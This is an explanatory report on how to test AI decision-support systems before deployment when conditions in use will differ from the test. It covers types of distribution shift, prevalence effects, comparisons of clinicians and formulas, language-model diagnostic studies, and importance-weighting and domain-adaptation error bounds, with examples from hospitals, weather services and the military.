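# Testing AI decision-support systems before deployment when conditions will differ from the test

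## Decision-support systems and distribution shift

A decision-support system is software that gives a forecast, score, diagnosis or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to find patients at risk, weather services use them to forecast storms, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence and compare plans. Most recent systems produce their output with a statistical model that developers train by fitting it to past cases.

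Developers normally test a system before release on new cases from the same source as its training data, but its users may work in another hospital, in another season or against another opponent. Distribution shift is the difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use, and it limits what a test before deployment can show. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, cite failures in medical imaging, clinical risk scores and language processing by models that had scored well on ordinary tests.

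### How people use these systems

A typical hospital example is a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool combines a patient's temperature, heart rate, blood tests and other records into a risk score, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A nurse or doctor then examines the patient and decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics. A weather service's system might forecast a 70% chance of more than 50 millimetres of rain over a river basin by the next morning. The duty forecaster compares that figure with radar and other forecasts, and decides whether to issue a flood warning.

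The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these systems in much the same way for armed conflict, as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a military staff might use one. Analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already nearby. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that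 the target escapes.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, is one such decision-support system. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, while Palantir maintains that humans select and approve them, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. A Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said that more than 100,000 personnel used the system by September 2026.

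A system that acts by itself carries out its own decisions, such as an insulin pump that adjusts the dose or a weapon that selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons (Directive 3000.09) does not cover decision-support systems. They dispute the presumption that having a human authorise the strike is enough of a safeguard. A ranked list has already narrowed the options when the commander reads it, and a commander short of time can hardly check it independently. Similarly, a hospital patient who sets off no alert may not be checked again. The system's output therefore needs testing even when a human makes the decision, and how people use that output needs a separate test.

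### The ordinary test

Developers begin with a set of past cases, each with inputs X (say, a patient's age, pulse and blood results) and a known outcome Y (sepsis or no sepsis). They shuffle the cases and set some aside, often a fifth. They train the system on the rest, then run it on the held-out cases and compare its outputs with the known outcomes. They test on held-out cases because a flexible model can reproduce the outcomes of its training cases almost perfectly and still fail on new ones.

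The resulting score supports a conclusion about future cases only if every case, past or future, is an independent draw from the same probability distribution, meaning the same set of possible cases with the same frequencies. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". If it holds and a system errs on 8% of 10,000 held-out cases, its true error rate lies within about half a percentage point of 8%, at the usual 95% confidence. More test cases narrow this margin, but the estimate still applies only to cases like those in the test.

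Shuffling a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets makes the two sets similar. If the data come from one hospital between 2015 and 2019, both sets cover the same wards, scanners and winters in nearly the same proportions, and neither includes patients from 2020 or from another hospital.

Held-out cases can misrepresent even the ward they came from. Ulichney and Coston point out that some outcomes are recorded only if someone decides to check for them. For example, a hospital knows the result of a diagnostic test only for the patients whom a doctor chose to test. Untested patients have no recorded outcome, so they are missing from both the training and evaluation data, although the finished tool will score patients like them.

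### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift means that the distribution of the test cases, P, differs from the distribution of the cases in use, Q. Writers also call it dataset shift, data shift or domain shift, and they define it differently. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, use "dataset shift" for a mismatch that makes a system underperform. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* counts any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The broader definition is more useful before deployment, when nobody yet knows whether a difference will do harm.

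Several things can separate Q from P. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, list a new region, season or operating condition among them, and also the collective behaviour of interacting agents, which is the usual situation in war. To sort the possibilities, statisticians break the joint distribution into factors, which they can do in two ways:

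P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the chance of an outcome given the inputs, such as sepsis given a fever. P(X | Y) is the reverse, such as the chance of a fever given sepsis.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes (Q(X) ≠ P(X)) while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same (Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X)). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. In an invented example, such a model errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients. If 80% of the test patients are under 65, the average error is 8%. In a clinic where only 30% are under 65, the average error is 15.5%, although the error rate within each age group is unchanged.

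Under **label shift**, the frequency of the outcomes changes, so Q(Y) differs from P(Y), but each outcome still shows itself in the same way, so Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector for chest X-rays, trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but more people have it in January. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the label shift assumption suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms.

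Under **concept shift**, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so that Q(Y | X) differs from P(Y | X). Finlayson and colleagues give the example of statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that made the predictions of cardiovascular risk models less accurate. A patient on the new treatment can have a lower risk than an otherwise similar patient in the old data. The definition of an outcome can also change. Butler and colleagues describe a revision of the sepsis criteria that replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, which changed who counted as a case.

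Label shift can be confused with concept shift because it also changes P(Y | X). During an epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than in an ordinary month. This change follows arithmetically from the new frequency of the disease. It makes sense to reserve the term "concept shift" for changes that the new frequency does not explain, such as when a new scanner renders the same tumour differently.

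The type of shift determines what a developer can do about it. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes covariate and label shift as often partly correctable, for instance by giving some old cases more weight, because part of the old relation between inputs and outcomes still holds. Concept shift removes that stable part, so the standard corrections are not guaranteed to work. Butler and colleagues give a hypothetical example of misidentifying the shift. A sepsis model loses accuracy at a second hospital, and investigators find that the inputs are distributed differently there, so they reweight the data to correct for covariate shift. Performance barely improves because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

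Butler and colleagues judge that several components usually change together in medicine, so pure cases are the exception. COVID-19 is an example. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients who triggered a daily alert from the Epic Sepsis Model rose from 9% to 21%. They could explain the rise by cancelled surgery and sicker remaining patients. Finlayson and colleagues pointed instead to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

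Slower changes can have smaller effects. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. The passage of time led to about one additional missed case and seven additional false alarms per 100 patients.

### The basic measures, and what prevalence does to them

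Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a tool scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk turn out to be ill.

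Label shift changes how common a disease is but not how it presents, so a tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same while its positive predictive value changes. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 1,000 patients of whom 10% have the disease, would be expected to flag 80 patients correctly and 90 wrongly, so 47% of those flagged would have the disease. If only 2% of the 1,000 had the disease, it would be expected to flag 16 correctly and 98 wrongly, and the share would fall to 14%.

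| Per 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, alert | 80 | 16 |
| Ill, no alert | 20 | 4 |
| Healthy, alert | 90 | 98 |
| Healthy, no alert | 810 | 882 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

The tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings. Lipton and colleagues prove that this must be so under label shift, because the output of a fixed tool depends on the disease only through the inputs. If ill patients present as before, the tool flags the same share of them. But nearly half of the alerts were correct in the test setting, and only one in seven is correct in the new one, so a nurse who answers them meets about six false alarms for every real case.

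The change does not show up in overall accuracy, which rises slightly, from 890 patients classified correctly at the first site to 898 at the second. AUROC stays the same because it compares one ill patient with one healthy patient, regardless of how many there are of each. Calibration, however, gets worse, because a tool that attached a 47% risk to each alert was well calibrated at the first site but overstates the risk more than threefold at the second.

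If the new prevalence is known, the evaluator can predict this without a new trial. The evaluator multiplies the number of ill patients in the old test by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 and the number of healthy ones by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. The 80 correct alerts become 16 and the 90 false ones become 98, so 14% of alerts are correct. If the prevalence is unknown, the evaluator may be able to estimate it from the share of patients flagged. The tool raises alerts for 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so if it flags 11.4% of patients at the new site, the prevalence π satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.114, which gives 2%. Lipton and colleagues generalise this equation to any number of outcomes.

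All of this assumes that the change is label shift. If the tool's only input is a single yes-or-no finding and the change at the new site is covariate shift instead, the chance of illness after an alert is still 47%, and the prevalence is about 7.5%. Both explanations fit the alert count of 114 per 1,000 equally well. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. An evaluator needs confirmed diagnoses from the new site, or knowledge of how the data arose, to choose between 14% and 47%.

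Sensitivity and specificity also vary more in practice than in the table. Settings with less disease often have milder disease. Butler and colleagues note that patients in general practice tend to be at an earlier stage of illness than patients in hospital, so when a tool moves from hospital to general practice, fewer patients may be ill and their signs of illness may be fainter.

### Rare cases and novel cases

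A rare case is of a kind with few examples in the training data, and a novel case is of a kind with none. Both can be dangerous in use, but they pose different problems for a tester.

Rare cases are hard to test because a test set may contain very few of them. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a test set of 10,000 contains about ten such patients. A tool that fails on all ten loses only 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy, so the failure is easy to miss. Scoring these patients separately helps, but ten are too few for a precise estimate. If the tool handles eight of them correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 such patients, and finding them through random sampling would take about 250,000 people. In a small dataset, the test set may contain no rare cases at all. If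 only ten cases of a kind exist and a random fifth of the data goes into the test set, about one split in nine leaves all ten out. Developers can overcome these problems with effort, by deliberately collecting rare cases from many hospitals or many years.

Neither random splitting nor reweighting can test a tool on a kind of case that the dataset lacks. A random split only divides the existing cases, and reweighting requires dividing a case's frequency in use by its frequency in the old data, which is zero. Lipton and colleagues therefore require the training data to contain examples of every class, a version of what statisticians call the overlap condition. Data from before COVID-19 did not meet this condition because they contained no cases of the disease. Butler and colleagues recall that the disease had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier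 patients under pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A tool that chose among the existing diagnoses would have had to give those patients a wrong one, and a test on data from 2019 would have included no such errors.

How novel a case is depends partly on what the tool has to predict. COVID-19 was a new disease, but every hospital was familiar with low blood oxygen, so past data were relevant to a model that estimated the risk of death from oxygen levels but not to one that diagnosed the disease. A storm stronger than any on record also obeys the same physics as weaker ones. Military staffs have less relevant knowledge to rely on. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Combat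 data are also scarce, and an enemy can deliberately create a novel case by changing tactics.

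## Comparisons with human experts on ordinary and unusual cases

A system that errs on rare or novel cases may still be worth using if people err on them more often. Researchers have compared formulas with experts since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually matched or beaten the experts on average. Far fewer studies show how the two compare on unusual cases.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

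In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of forecasting from the facts of a case. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. The rule can be an equation, a table of past frequencies or a computer program, and its inputs can include an expert's ratings.

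*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after reading their files and interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

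Meehl found about 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas in 1954. Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and Meehl had already described its main results. The reviewers counted a win only if the difference in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice, roughly that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard the formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and 64 were about even. The full review found an average advantage of about 10% for the formulas. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies they won had nothing obvious in common. The formula never had more information than the clinicians, and in most studies it had less.

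In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) attributes the result to the kind of problem Meehl considered, in which there are only a few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and predictions are judged on average. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 80 of them will recover. A rule that predicts recovery for everyone is right for 80 patients. A doctor who tries to pick out the 20 exceptions from the same records can only guess, and would be right for about 68 patients. To beat the rule, the doctor needs information that isn't in the records.

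Grove and Meehl's review provides little evidence about unusual cases because they took one typical difference from each study, which combines routine and unusual patients. They also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement but the formula had to answer every time, because the clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases. This made the comparison fair, but it left out the ability to recognise when a case is too unusual to judge, which matters under distribution shift.

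Grove and Meehl consider the objection that a formula from elsewhere may not suit a new clinic. They reply that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it would still be ahead after losing 10% in the move. They add that clinicians trained elsewhere also bring habits of judgement that may transfer no better. The argument is persuasive for moderate shifts, but they make an exception for a clinic with positive reason to think its patients are extremely unlike those in the studies.

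### The broken-leg problem

Meehl also described a situation in which a person should overrule the formula. In the version he published in 1957, an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because none of the 750 cases used to build and check it included one.

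The professor is a novel case in the sense used here. People can handle it without data on broken legs and cinemas because they know that a broken leg makes it hard to move and that going to the cinema requires moving. The formula doesn't include this knowledge.

The standard objection to letting experts override a formula in unusual cases is that they see exceptions too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) makes this argument, citing an experiment by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly, or 75% when they also saw the formula's result. They would have reached 83% by accepting that result every time, so their departures from it caused more errors than they corrected.

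Overruling a yes-or-no prediction raises accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overruled. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, ten are "broken legs", in which an unusual fact makes the formula's prediction wrong. An expert correctly overrules the formula in all ten, but also overrules it in 50 ordinary cases, where it is right 80% of the time. The expert corrects 20 errors (the ten broken legs and ten of the 50 ordinary cases) and introduces 40 new ones, so accuracy falls by two percentage points.

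The balance changes if some errors are worse than others. If an error on a broken-leg case does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the expert prevents 110 units of harm and causes 40. Leli and Filskov's result is good evidence that clinicians overrule formulas too often on a typical set of patients. But a typical set contains few true exceptions, so the result doesn't show that clinicians are wrong about those.

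### Language models and physicians on difficult diagnoses

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read a doctor's notes and name any disease, so they aren't limited to the short lists of outcomes in Meehl's problems. Researchers often test them on clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, teaching cases in which a doctor reasons through a puzzling illness before learning the confirmed diagnosis. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre, ranks these cases among the hardest diagnostic puzzles in medicine.

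In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024, on 143 of these cases. According to Epocrates, the model listed the correct diagnosis among its candidates in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. For 136 of the cases, the researchers also asked which test to order next. The model chose the correct test 87.5% of the time and an unhelpful one 1.5% of the time, according to *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*.

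NEJM Journal Watch reports that Google's AMIE, a medical language model, listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians on more than 300 cases from the same series. It did so even though the physicians had test results and AMIE had only the history of the illness.

These results are evidence that language models can handle more than routine patients. But most of the cases are rare rather than novel in the sense used here. A disease that a doctor sees once in a career may be described in hundreds of journal articles, and a language model can train on all of them. The training data may also include the published cases themselves. Each case also has a confirmed diagnosis, which the first patients with a new disease lack.

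Brodeur and colleagues also used real emergency records. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the study by allenlimd, points out that at triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model identified the diagnosis in 67% of cases and two attending physicians did so in 50–55%. By admission, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Only this one of the six experiments compared the model and physicians directly on the same cases. The other five relied on physicians' scores from earlier publications, with different cases and graders, so their much larger gaps are weaker evidence that the model is better.

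The emergency comparison also used only written records, as Smithsonian Magazine notes, so doctors couldn't learn anything from seeing the patient, which is how they would notice a broken leg. Seeing patients may not have changed the result much, since the counsellors of 1943 did worse than an equation even after interviewing their students, but this experiment can't settle the question.

In another part of the study, which used 20 simulated patients, o1-preview earned a perfect mark for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But the model was not meaningfully better at including "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must rule out even when they are unlikely.

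A 2026 study of 21 models found that they were weak at listing possible diagnoses when information was scarce. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. Newer models generally did better. The weakness with scarce information is compatible with the emergency results, since a model can do badly with little information and still do better than a doctor who has no more information than it does.

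There is less evidence on complex questions from practising doctors. MedINT's *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026) announces a study in *PLOS Digital Health* that compared language models with trained human researchers. One question concerned a pregnant woman with a rare clotting disorder who was awaiting a caesarean section. In this and other cases, the models gave authoritative-sounding answers that cited irrelevant literature or misread laboratory values. Physicians' satisfaction with an answer did not reflect its accuracy. MedINT sells human checking of such answers, and its announcement gives no error rates, so the announcement is better evidence of how models can fail than of how often they do.

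### Revising a judgement when the facts change

An unusual case often looks ordinary until a new fact doesn't fit. Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, test how people respond to new facts. A question might describe a patient with chest pain, suggest a blood clot in the lung, and add that the patient has just taken a long flight. The candidate rates how much the new fact raises or lowers the likelihood of a clot, usually on a scale from −2 to +2.

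*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that examiners score an answer by its agreement with a panel of experts. In the usual scheme, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit, and other answers earn partial credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose them. If nine experts chose +1 and three chose +2, an answer of +1 earns one point and an answer of +2 earns a third of a point.

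In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared four language models from 2024 with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, at 63.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lowest, at 54.4%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, although it usually does better than GPT-4o on other medical tests.

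AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the published study attributed this failure to overconfidence. McCoy told ICT&health that advanced models often give too much weight to trivial details and fail to change their conclusions when a patient's information changes.

These results suggest a weakness that diagnostic puzzles don't reveal, but the scoring limits what they can show, because a model that judged a new fact better than the panel did would lose marks. The panel's agreement is also a poor standard for novel cases, where the experts may be wrong. The models in the preprint are now about two years old.

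Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, compared models' estimates with what happened to patients. They took the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator, and asked models at several points to estimate the risk of ventilation within 24 hours. They gave the models either the patient's current state alone or that state plus the model's own previous estimate. Including the earlier estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of comparisons and more accurate in 30%. All eight models were less accurate on average when given their earlier estimates.

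Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate supplied to the main model. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they kept the earlier estimate fixed and changed the breathing measurements. The model's risk estimate nearly always moved in the right direction, but it rose by 45 points in response to strong signs of worsening and fell by only 26 in response to equally strong signs of improvement. Part of this difference arises because a low estimate has less room to fall, but some remained after they adjusted for that.

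A system that keeps too close to its first estimate could be slow to detect that a patient who first seemed ordinary is not. However, the study's main model, Qwen3-8B, was a poor predictor. Its AUROC was about 0.54, close to chance. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. The models were small, and no physicians took part, so the study can't show whether doctors hold on to their first impressions any less.

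### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the results are known. Neither the people nor the AI systems can have memorised the answers, which removes one weakness of tests on published medical cases.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, a continuing forecasting contest. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, and the best language model had 0.101. Extending the trend, the institute projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In Metaculus's summer 2025 tournament, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth, ahead of most human entrants.

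These questions concern new events, but few are unprecedented. ForecastBench draws about half of its questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. A forecaster can do well on those by checking how often similar changes happened before. Tournament questions also tend to be ones that will have a clear answer within weeks or months, and they cannot cover events that nobody has imagined.

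A few surprises could still reverse the ranking. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to an event that then happens has a squared error of 0.96. Five such errors in 200 questions add 0.024 to the average, more than the gap between the superforecasters and the best model. Two forecasters could therefore have similar scores when few surprises occur, yet differ greatly in how well they would handle one.

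### Unfamiliar puzzles and unfamiliar crises

In a January 2025 debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Sarah Mineiro argued that a missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, and that software which analysed the warning data faster would give the president more time to decide. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, replied that AI systems cannot adapt to novelty at all, and that a system facing a situation outside its training data is "effectively blind". He expected AI to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis because no training data exist for one.

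ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, directly tests one kind of adaptation. Each puzzle is a small game without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. People can solve all of the games. In the April revision of the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the best leading model scored 0.50%. The foundation later measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with different supporting software, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

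These scores contradict Scharre's general claim, since some AI systems can now work out rules that nobody gave them. They are less relevant to his example. A player of these games can try a move, see the result and try another, and a mistake wastes only a few moves. A doctor cannot try three treatments on a patient and then start over, and a treatment's effects may take weeks to appear. In a nuclear crisis there may be only one decision, and the opponent may be hiding the information that matters.

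The result also applies only to the systems tested. A sepsis tool that turns 30 measurements into a risk score cannot explore, so Astra's progress is no evidence of how that tool would handle a new disease. Even Astra's results depended heavily on the surrounding software, as the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% shows, so a hospital or military staff would have to test that software too.

Scharre contrasts AI with people who can "flexibly respond to novel conditions". People can draw on general knowledge, as in the broken-leg case. But nobody has managed a nuclear exchange, and the lack of data that makes an AI system hard to train also makes human judgement hard to assess.

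### Why an average win can hide a loss

Suppose a hospital compares a system with its doctors on 1,000 patients, 980 of them ordinary and 20 unusual.

| | System | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 980 ordinary cases | 882 (90%) | 833 (85%) |
| Correct on 20 unusual cases | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| Correct overall | 890 (89.0%) | 849 (84.9%) |

Overall, the system is about four percentage points more accurate than the doctors, although it is right half as often as they are on the unusual cases. It makes 49 fewer errors on ordinary patients and eight more on unusual ones. If an error on an unusual patient does more than about six times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one, the doctors are the better choice. The doctors can also be more accurate overall if unusual cases become more common, as in an epidemic. At these rates, that happens once unusual cases exceed about 11% of the total.

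The hospital could learn this only by scoring the doctors separately on the unusual cases, and few studies do so. One obstacle is time. A precise estimate needs about 250 unusual cases, and if five doctors each spent 20 minutes on every case, the comparison would take them more than 400 hours in total. A developer can easily run the system on the same cases, and so may be tempted to test the system thoroughly but take the doctors' score from an older study.

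Another obstacle is that the diagnosis used as the correct answer often comes from doctors. If every doctor who saw a patient missed the disease, the record may contain the wrong diagnosis, and the comparison would then count their mistake as correct. Autopsies and long follow-up can reveal some of these mistakes, but they take time and cover only some patients.

Evaluators cannot score an AI system or human experts on events that have never happened. A military staff can compare a system with its officers on past intelligence reports or in an exercise, but neither the system nor the officers have a track record in the crisis the staff is preparing for.

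## What theory can and cannot guarantee

An evaluator can sometimes use test cases from one setting to calculate how a system would perform in another. The calculation depends on assumptions about how the two settings differ, and statisticians have worked out which assumptions are enough. They have also proved that some questions cannot be answered however many test cases an evaluator collects.

### Reweighting the test cases

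Let P again be the distribution of the test cases and Q the distribution of the cases in use. Under covariate shift only the mix of cases changes. Let p(x) be the frequency of cases of kind x in the test, q(x) their frequency in use, and e(x) the system's error rate on them. Since e(x) is the same in both settings,

error under Q = Σ q(x) × e(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × e(x)

The first sum averages the error rates over the cases in use. The second multiplies and divides each term by p(x), which turns it into an average over the test cases, with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x), called the importance weight. An evaluator who knows these weights can estimate the error in use without any outcomes from the new setting.

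The same ratio can help in training. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that, in large samples, it is the best weight for fitting a model too simple to describe the data fully. Equal weights work better if the model is correctly specified.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, 900 are of a common kind and 100 are of a rare kind, but the two kinds will occur equally often once the system is in use.

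| | Common kind | Rare kind | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) | 85 (8.5%) |
| Weight | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |
| Weighted errors | 25 | 200 | 225 (22.5%) |

The system would err on 22.5% of cases in use, more than twice its test error of 8.5%.

The corrected figure is less precise because the 100 rare cases now carry half of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 1,000² / 2,778, or about 360 cases. The 95% margin of error grows from under two percentage points to about five. With ten rare cases in the test, the effective sample size would be about 40.

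Without overlap, some kinds of case that arise in use are missing from the test, so there are no results to weight for them and the evaluator can give only a range for the error rate. Suppose a tenth of the cases in use are of these missing kinds and the system errs on 22.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 20% if it gets every missing case right and about 30% if it gets every one wrong. A larger test of the same kinds of case would not narrow that range.

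Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that weighted test errors are almost exactly right on average under covariate shift, whatever the model, training method or measure of error. In one simulation, they fitted straight lines to a curve, using training inputs centred on 1 and later inputs centred on 2. They chose among several ways of fitting the line by testing each on held-out training data. The lines chosen with weighted tests had an average error of 0.077 on the later inputs, compared with 0.356 for those chosen without weights and 0.069 for the best possible choices. Sugiyama and colleagues call this "weak" extrapolation because a few of the training cases came from the new region, which means the later cases were rare but not novel in the terms used here.

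Their proof assumes that the evaluator knows the weights. In practice people rarely know Q directly, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so the evaluator needs at least a sample of inputs from the new setting. Estimating p and q separately and then dividing tends to work poorly, according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*. A common alternative is to mix old and new inputs in equal numbers and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of being new, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a future crisis there are no new inputs to sample, so the evaluator has to guess the mix or make a worst-case estimate over a range of mixes.

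### A bound that does not assume covariate shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on the error in use that holds even if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes:

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The guarantee covers systems that sort cases into two classes, and it holds for every model in a chosen family. One such family is all the rules that add up nine weighted measurements and compare the total with a threshold.

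The error under P is the ordinary test error. The divergence d(P, Q) measures how much the two sets of inputs differ, based on how often pairs of models from this family disagree on them. ½d is the largest gap, across all pairs, between the share of test cases on which two models disagree and the share of cases in use on which they disagree. Estimating it requires inputs from both settings but no outcomes. The evaluator again trains a classifier to tell test inputs from inputs in use. If the best classifier of the right form misclassifies 40% of each group, ½d is 1 − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.2, which adds 20 percentage points to the limit. If it separates the groups perfectly, ½d is 1 and the limit is useless, since no error rate exceeds 100%. Finding the best classifier usually takes too much computation, so evaluators use a good one instead, and if it misses some of the differences, the settings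 appear more alike than they are.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors under P and Q that any single model in the family can achieve. Calculating it requires outcomes from the new setting, because it includes the error rate there. It is large when no single model predicts well in both settings. This could happen with statins, for example. If the records do not show who takes them, patients on the drugs look the same in the data as earlier patients did, so d could be close to zero while λ is large.

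The bound follows from comparing the system with the model that achieves λ, here called the joint model. The system's error under Q is at most the joint model's error under Q plus the share of cases in use on which the two disagree. That share is at most ½d higher than the share of test cases on which they disagree. They can disagree on a test case only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of test cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their errors under P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

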